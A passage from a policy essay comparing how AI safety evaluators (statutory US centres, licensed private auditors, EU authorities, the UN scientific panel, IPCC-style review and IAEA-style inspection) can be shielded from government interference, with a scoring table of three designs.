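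Voting rules are less dependable. Congress could require a large majority of a bipartisan board to approve any decision to withhold a report, so that members of the minority party could insist on publication. After *Slaughter*, however, a president might dismiss those members.

### The European rules

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments to give them enough money and staff. It doesn't require the "complete independence" that the European Court of Justice enforced against Germany's federal states, so a government could argue that a minister may supervise the authority as long as nobody biases its decisions.

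The Act is stricter where the state itself uses the AI. For high-risk systems in policing, border control, courts and elections, Article 74 requires supervision by the data protection authority or by another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The strictest rule makes sense here because faulty software in a police force embarrasses the government more than faulty software in a shop. But the rule doesn't cover systems that are exempt on national security grounds, and the duties for these high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

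The Act also creates a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. These rules protect the panel's conclusions well. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert", but the Commission decides whether to investigate, and the Act does not oblige it to publish the alert.

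### Private auditors

Private auditors don't work for a minister, but someone has to license them, pay them and give them access. Under the Great American draft, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to hire an "independent verification organization" twice a year. The auditor would have the right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. Its report would have to describe any important limits the developer placed on its access.

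The developer would choose and pay the auditor, and CAISI's director would license it. To get a licence, an auditor would have to submit its proposed methods for approval. The director would have to revoke the licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough, or on any other finding that the auditor couldn't do its job. An honest director could use these grounds to remove a lax auditor, but one who wanted to please the White House could use them against an auditor that had embarrassed a favoured company. The draft's licensing rules require independence from the AI industry but don't mention independence from the government.

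The draft also limits what the auditors look for. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or loss of control. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an auditor would have no duty to examine dangers from the armed forces' lawful use of a model.

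The proposal's best safeguard is that reports would go to more than one government, because state attorneys general could opt to receive them. If a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the matter within seven days to the US Attorney General and to every state attorney general who had opted in. Most states elect their attorney general, and many of these officials would belong to the party out of power in Washington, so a federal official who suppressed a report couldn't count on the state attorneys general to keep quiet.

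The public would see much less. The draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests, and the director would publish only summaries that combine the findings, redacting whatever they judged necessary for national security and other reasons. Auditors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. Few firms would take on the work without some protection, but this immunity would leave the government's power to take away licences as the main check on careless auditors.

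States have started to act on their own. California passed laws in 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits (SB 315), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Two California bills, in the versions legislators debated in 2025, show how much the state's role can vary. SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw that designation. AB 1405 would have had auditors enrol with a state agency, to which anyone could report misconduct. Enrolment gives officials less control over an auditor's methods than designation does, but the public has less assurance that the auditor is competent.

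The external auditors in the White House Accord of September 2026 don't need a licence, so officials have none to revoke. The auditors report to an independent committee of each company's board, according to Crowell & Moring, and the one-page accord doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", so the companies would help write the standards for their own audits.

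Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator may see a dangerous model months before a government tester does, and may notice if staff ignore a warning. But AP points out that the developers can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. An evaluator who could lose access next month has much the same reason for caution as an agency director without a fixed term. It would help to give evaluators fixed-term contracts that the company could end early only by publishing its reasons. It would also help to pay them from a fund to which several developers contribute, since no single developer could then cut off an evaluator's income.

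### International bodies and who approves their text

An international body can issue findings that no single government controls. Its independence from governments as a group depends on who chooses its members and who approves what they write.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for the first edition, published in January 2025. The advisers commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final text. UK AISI provides the secretariat, so British ministers have some influence over its staff and funding.

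The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. The panel must produce a report each year, and its founding resolution gives governments no right to approve the wording. But the resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of the subjects that governments most want to keep secret.

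The network of AI institutes that has run joint tests is less independent because its members are government bodies or the European Commission's own office, and each brings its own government's influence into the network.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments do approve the text. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau that the governments elect selects the authors. The authors write long chapters, which outside experts and governments review, and then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to the wording. The authors attend and can reject a change that contradicts the chapters.

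This procedure protects the summary against false statements much better than against omissions. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that the grouping would affect climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the lead authors, complained that getting the section on international cooperation approved had meant deleting almost three-quarters of its text. The deleted material remained publicly available in the underlying report.

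A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But line-by-line approval could badly weaken a summary about AI, because a Chinese delegate could block a sentence about censorship and an American one could block a sentence about biased hiring software. If governments insist on approving a summary, the authors should publish the full report first, so that readers can see what the delegates removed.

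### Inspectors who need consent

Bengio's writers and the UN panel review published research. They cannot demand access to a model to test it, so they may never see a result that a government withholds. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, has inspectors who count material, take samples, and install seals and cameras.

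Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depend on states' consent at several stages. A state has to sign a safeguards agreement, and it can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. The standard agreement focuses on material the state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

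North Korea shows the strength and the limit of such inspections. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples and found that the country's account of its plutonium couldn't be right. North Korea had no free press or independent courts, but the inspectors didn't need them because they reported to an organisation in Vienna. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council, but the Council didn't get North Korea to allow the inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002.

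The nuclear inspection system also places fewer obligations on the strongest states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States and China are among the five, and each accepts inspections only at civilian sites that it has offered. Both also lead in AI, so an AI inspectorate would need their consent most.

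### Scores for three designs

The table uses the invented institute's legal scores: 1 if the law or the body's founding rules forbid a government to intervene, 0.5 if a government can intervene only in public, and 0 if it can intervene in secret.

| Control point | Statutory centre (AI Security and Innovation Act) | Licensed auditor (Great American draft) | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
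| Scope | 0.5: the centre must publish its definition of the systems it covers | 0.5: the law defines the risks, and officials add requirements by public regulation | 0.5: governments set the mandate in a public resolution |
| Method | 0: nothing stops officials from dictating a test | 0: the director approves methods and needn't publish them | 1: members choose their own methods |
| Findings | 0: nothing in the bill forbids officials to alter a report | 1: the auditor certifies the report, and the law forbids knowing misstatements | 1: no government approves the text |
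| Publication | 0: the director may withhold any evaluation | 0: the public gets only redacted summaries | 1: the panel must report every year |
| Staff and money | 0.5: the Secretary can replace the director, but could hardly hide it | 0.5: the director can revoke a licence, but could hardly hide it | 0.5: governments vote on the members |

Some of these scores are debatable. The statutory centre gets half a point for scope even though it doesn't have to announce which tests it has chosen not to run. The auditor gets 0 for publication, although state attorneys general might make a suppressed finding public.

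The UN panel scores best, but it is the only one of the three that tests no models. *Slaughter* may produce a similar pattern in American law, where it is probably easier for Congress to protect a body that only measures than one that regulates. A government gives up little by leaving alone a body that has no access to government secrets and no power to restrain the country's companies.

### Where courts and the press are not independent

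The public learned of CAISI's publication halt because officials talked to reporters, and members of Congress could then demand reasons. A statute or an audit licence protects evaluators' independence much less in a country where nobody can safely talk to the press or demand reasons from the government.

In China, a law guaranteeing an AI testing institute's independence would be subordinate to the Communist Party's leadership of national security work, and no court could be expected to enforce it against the Party. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters far more to an agency's independence than the wording of its statute. Licensed auditors would be no better protected, because the Cyberspace Administration of China could withdraw their licences, with no independent judge to hear an appeal and no newspaper free to report it.

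International inspection relies least on domestic institutions, as the plutonium samples from North Korea show. Work with a narrow technical remit can continue for years in such countries, with interruptions when it touches something sensitive. Russia, for example, hosts stations that send measurements to the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data. Outsiders noticed at once because the stations normally report every day. Russian officials said sharing such data was voluntary.

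An AI body with a similarly narrow remit might run an agreed set of tests on every major model released in the participating countries. The tests would cover pathogens, cyberattacks and self-replication, but not politics. The body would send each result to all the governments at the same time, so that none could edit it first. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to want such results, and Chinese laboratories already publish similar findings about Chinese models.

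The body's remit would be most at risk when a result embarrassed officials and not just a company. The government might then withdraw from the arrangement, stop submitting models, or keep the body running but steer it towards trivial dangers. A fixed list of tests and a fixed reporting date would at least make these moves visible abroad, where the press can report them. People inside the country might still hear nothing, and the body couldn't help them with political uses of AI, such as censorship and surveillance, because its remit would exclude these from the start.
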